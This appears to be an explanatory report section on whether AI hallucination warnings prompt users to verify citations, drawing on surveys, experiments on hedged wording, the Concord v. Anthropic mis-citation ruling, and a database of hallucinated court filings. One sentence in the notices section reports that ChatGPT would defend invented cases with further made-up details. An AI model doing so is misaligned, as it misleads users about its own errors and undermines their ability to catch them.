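In the 2024 citation warning, Claude asked users to double-check its citations, so the warning's value depended on whether they did. A student who reads that Claude may have hallucinated five papers can feel uneasy about them and still paste them into an essay. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares earlier research and groups it by whether it deals mainly with scepticism, verification or reliance (using the answer). Much of the experimental evidence is about scepticism and reliance, not the verification that the warning was meant to prompt.

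### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other websites.

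These are self-reports, and people may exaggerate a habit they think they should have. "At least some of the time" could also mean one answer in fifty. The survey still suggests that most people already know AI can be wrong, so a warning with no other information adds little.

Respondents also marked the words they liked and disliked in sample notices. They disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to advice to check the results. The citation warning contained both a general warning and advice to check.

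Checking also takes time. Kelley and colleagues cite a survey in which office workers described verifying AI output against its sources but said a lack of time limited how critically they could think. At two minutes per reference, a user would need twenty minutes to check a list of ten that Claude wrote in seconds.

### How much the wording matters

The phrase that introduces an answer can change whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", and only 4% relied on one that began "I may not be entirely correct, maybe it's". The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. If so, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is only four judgments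 and could easily be chance, unlike the gap between 4% and 96%.

In 2024, Claude was supposed to say something close to "I may not be entirely correct." In the experiment, that phrase came directly before a single short answer, whereas Claude was supposed to put its reminder about obscure facts at the end, after the user had read everything else.

Two larger experiments by Kim and colleagues, both cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026), used more realistic answers. In the 2024 experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedging ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker and statistically insignificant effect. Claude's warnings were in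 the first person, which on this evidence was the better choice.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities. Participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The study used 350 multiple-choice questions for each of two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 336 trivia questions for a version of GPT-4o. The researchers picked questions across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

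In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations and overestimated how often the models were right. Their judgments also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. In the second, 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had varied by expressed confidence and length, with three levels of each. Hedged wording lowered readers' confidence, while longer explanations raised it even when the answers were no more accurate.

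The researchers then looked at cases where the answer's wording matched the model's confidence. Readers' estimates became more accurate, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A warning with the same text every time could produce only the first improvement. The length effect also works against a reminder at the end of a long answer, because the answer has already raised the reader's confidence.

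Participants in this study judged answers without looking anything up, so the results show what they believed. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a reference exists has a good reason to check it, but may still not bother.

### Notices, warnings on answers and links on claims

A developer can put a general notice on the page, attach a warning to one answer, or mark a single claim. The case for the general notice is weakest, because most people have probably stopped noticing it after a few days. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) adds that mistakes will become more surprising as systems improve, even though warnings stay up long after errors have become rare.

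The experiments on wording suggest that a warning on one answer can have more effect, but readers still can't tell from it which of ten references to look up.

For single claims, the usual aid is a link to a source rather than a warning. In the later of Kim and colleagues' experiments, with 308 participants, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. An explanation without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that people rated true claims as more accurate when each one linked to the analysis behind it. But every claim in that experiment was true, so the links could simply have made people more trusting.

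The pages Claude links to often don't support its claims. Readers can discover this by opening the link, but those who take the link itself as proof are worse off than they would be without one.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), trust in chatbots helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. People more familiar with chatbots also did worse when it was wrong. So a notice written for newcomers may miss the regular users who have stopped checking.

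In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI tool to make diagrams, with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. Errors in a diagram are easy to see, but an invented reference looks like a real one until somebody searches for it. Users who never check references therefore don't see the errors that would teach them to check.

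### The standing notice in the Claude app

The Claude app has its own general notice, separate from anything Claude writes. In June 2025, a user quoted by TechSparx (2025) saw this text in the chat window: "Claude can make mistakes. Please double check cited sources." Claude had just misdiagnosed a problem with the user's phone. Checking cited sources wouldn't have helped much, because the mistake was in Claude's conclusion.

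The notice's reference to cited sources suits an app that can search, and Anthropic had launched search three months earlier. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic’s AI chatbot Claude can now search for web results* reported at the launch that Claude would show direct quotes with their sources so that users could check them. Anthropic plausibly rewrote the notice for search, but one quotation from June isn't enough to show that the wording had changed.

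An older copy of Anthropic's help page on incorrect answers tells users not to treat Claude as a singular source of truth and to scrutinise high-stakes advice. The current page keeps this and adds a paragraph on reviewing the sources Claude cites from web searches. The company's terms of service, as quoted by ConductAtlas, go further and tell users not to rely on any output without confirming it independently. Hardly anyone checks every chatbot answer, and the clause probably does more to limit Anthropic's liability than to change what users do.

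OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggested that such warnings might not do much. A lawyer had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented, even though every page of ChatGPT carried the line "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Willison (2023) called that warning clearly inadequate because ChatGPT would also defend its inventions with new details.

### The wrong reference in Concord v. Anthropic

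The best-documented failure to catch one of Claude's citation errors happened to Anthropic's own lawyers. Concord and other music publishers had sued the company in October 2023, alleging that Claude reproduced their song lyrics. By spring 2025, the two sides were arguing over how many Claude conversations Anthropic had to hand over so that the publishers could see how often users asked for lyrics. Anthropic offered one million, while the other side wanted 24.4 million, according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*

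Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, defended the smaller number in a sworn statement dated April 30, the *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic’s Sampling Proposal* (2025). Her calculation allowed a relative margin of error of 25%, so if one conversation in 10,000 involved lyrics, the estimate could be off by a quarter of that rate in either direction. Chen wrote that statisticians widely accept this margin for extremely rare events, citing three sources in a footnote, the first of which was partly wrong.

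| Detail | In the footnote | In the real article |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel | Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke |
| Title | "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" | "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events" (main title) |
| Journal and year | *The American Statistician*, 2024 | Same |
| Volume, pages and link | Correct | Same |

The publishers raised the problem at a hearing on May 13. Their lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, thought Chen had probably used Claude to develop her argument and find support for it. Music Business Worldwide's *Did Anthropic’s own AI generate a ‘hallucination’ in legal defense* reported that Sy Damle, for Anthropic, called it a "mis-citation" and accused the publishers of holding the point back. The judge, Susan van Keulen, replied that a missed citation and an AI hallucination were very different, and told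 Anthropic to investigate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025) reported that a simple Google search found no other reference to an article with that title.

Two days later, Ivana Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's lawyers, explained what had happened in the *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). A colleague at her firm, Latham & Watkins, had found the real article through a Google search. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. It also made smaller errors in two other references, changing the title of a web page from "Computing Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation" and the name of a company from "Windward Environmental" to "Lower Windward Environmental".

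The publishers asked how Claude could have ignored the details of a linked article and made up something else. Claude may never have opened the page, though Dukanovic's statement doesn't settle whether it did. The link contains the journal's serial number and the year 2024, so Claude could have identified the journal and year from the address alone and guessed the rest.

The lawyers did check the footnote. Dukanovic states that the team clicked the link, read the article, and confirmed that it supported Chen's point. They also corrected the volume and page numbers. Chen had reviewed the article too. None of them noticed that the title and authors at the top of the article differed from those in the footnote.

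The team's check was in some ways better than the one recommended in the 2024 warning, because they read the source instead of only confirming that it existed. But they were checking whether the article supported the claim, and the link took them to an article that they thought did. If they had searched for the title instead, they would have found nothing and known immediately that something was wrong. Since Claude had been given the link, they may also have assumed that the names and title were correct and only the numbers needed checking.

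A reminder probably wouldn't have helped. The lawyers represented the company that makes Claude, so they presumably knew that it could invent references. The published prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in April 2025, also didn't clearly require a reminder when a user asked Claude to format a reference.

The parties also disputed whether the article supported Chen. It recommends a relative margin between 10% and 50%, which includes 25%. In *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), Concord Music Group objected that this doesn't make 25% a settled standard. The publishers have a point, since the recommended range supports using 25% but not the claim that statisticians widely accept it.

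Van Keulen ruled on May 23 in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She called the mistake "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but found it less grave than it had first appeared, because the article existed and a person had found it. The manual check still concerned her, and she wrote that it was unclear how a human reader could have missed a completely different title. She struck the paragraph of Chen's declaration that relied on the footnote and noted that the error undermined the credibility of the whole document. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025) gives the same account. Anthropic had to produce five million records, based on a margin of about 11.3%.

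The citation gave wrong details for a real work, so by the usual definitions it was not fabricated. This is only one case, and it became public because opposing lawyers had a strong reason to look for faults.

### Counting court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has kept a public database of such court decisions since April 2025. It had 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details.

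A case normally enters the database only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. Most entries involve invented case law, but some involve false quotations or inaccurate descriptions of real cases. Many courts only issued a warning rather than a punishment.

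The people responsible include judges, prosecutors and an arbitrator. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search. Someone who gets an answer that way may not think of it as coming from a chatbot.

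Few entries can be tied to Claude. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers (Vaquill, 2026). Only 117 named any tool, with 14 mentioning Claude and about 57 mentioning ChatGPT or a GPT model. The count excludes 885 US entries for people who represented themselves and all entries from other countries. Even when the database names Claude, the attribution can be uncertain. For example, one entry from May 2026 reads "Claude or ChatGPT". Comparing Claude's share with ChatGPT's would also require knowing how many lawyers used each.

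Recent figures suggest a decline. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

Some of the fall probably reflects a delay in adding decisions to the database. If those numbers cover the whole database, it holds 1,390 cases, 944 of them from before 2026. But at the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712. That would mean Charlotin has since added more than 200 older decisions, and the counts for the latest quarters will likely grow in the same way.

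### Why the cases don't give a rate

A case invented by a model enters Charlotin's database only if the user files it without catching the error, an opponent or judge notices, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Every entry therefore shows that somebody's checking failed or never happened. The database omits lawyers who looked up a case, found nothing and deleted it.

If chatbots give lawyers 1,000 invented cases and the lawyers catch 90% of them, 100 end up in court. If chatbots give them 10,000 and the lawyers catch 99%, 100 still end up in court. The database would look the same in both situations, even though lawyers in the first miss invented cases at ten times the rate.

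Courts also catch more false citations than most readers would, because the other side's lawyers look up the cases and gain from exposing a false one. A school essay or a company report rarely gets that scrutiny, and invented references in scholarly papers can survive peer review. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right about court filings, where a lawyer who doesn't check risks a fine or suspension. Most people who ask Claude for references risk much less, so they have less reason to check.
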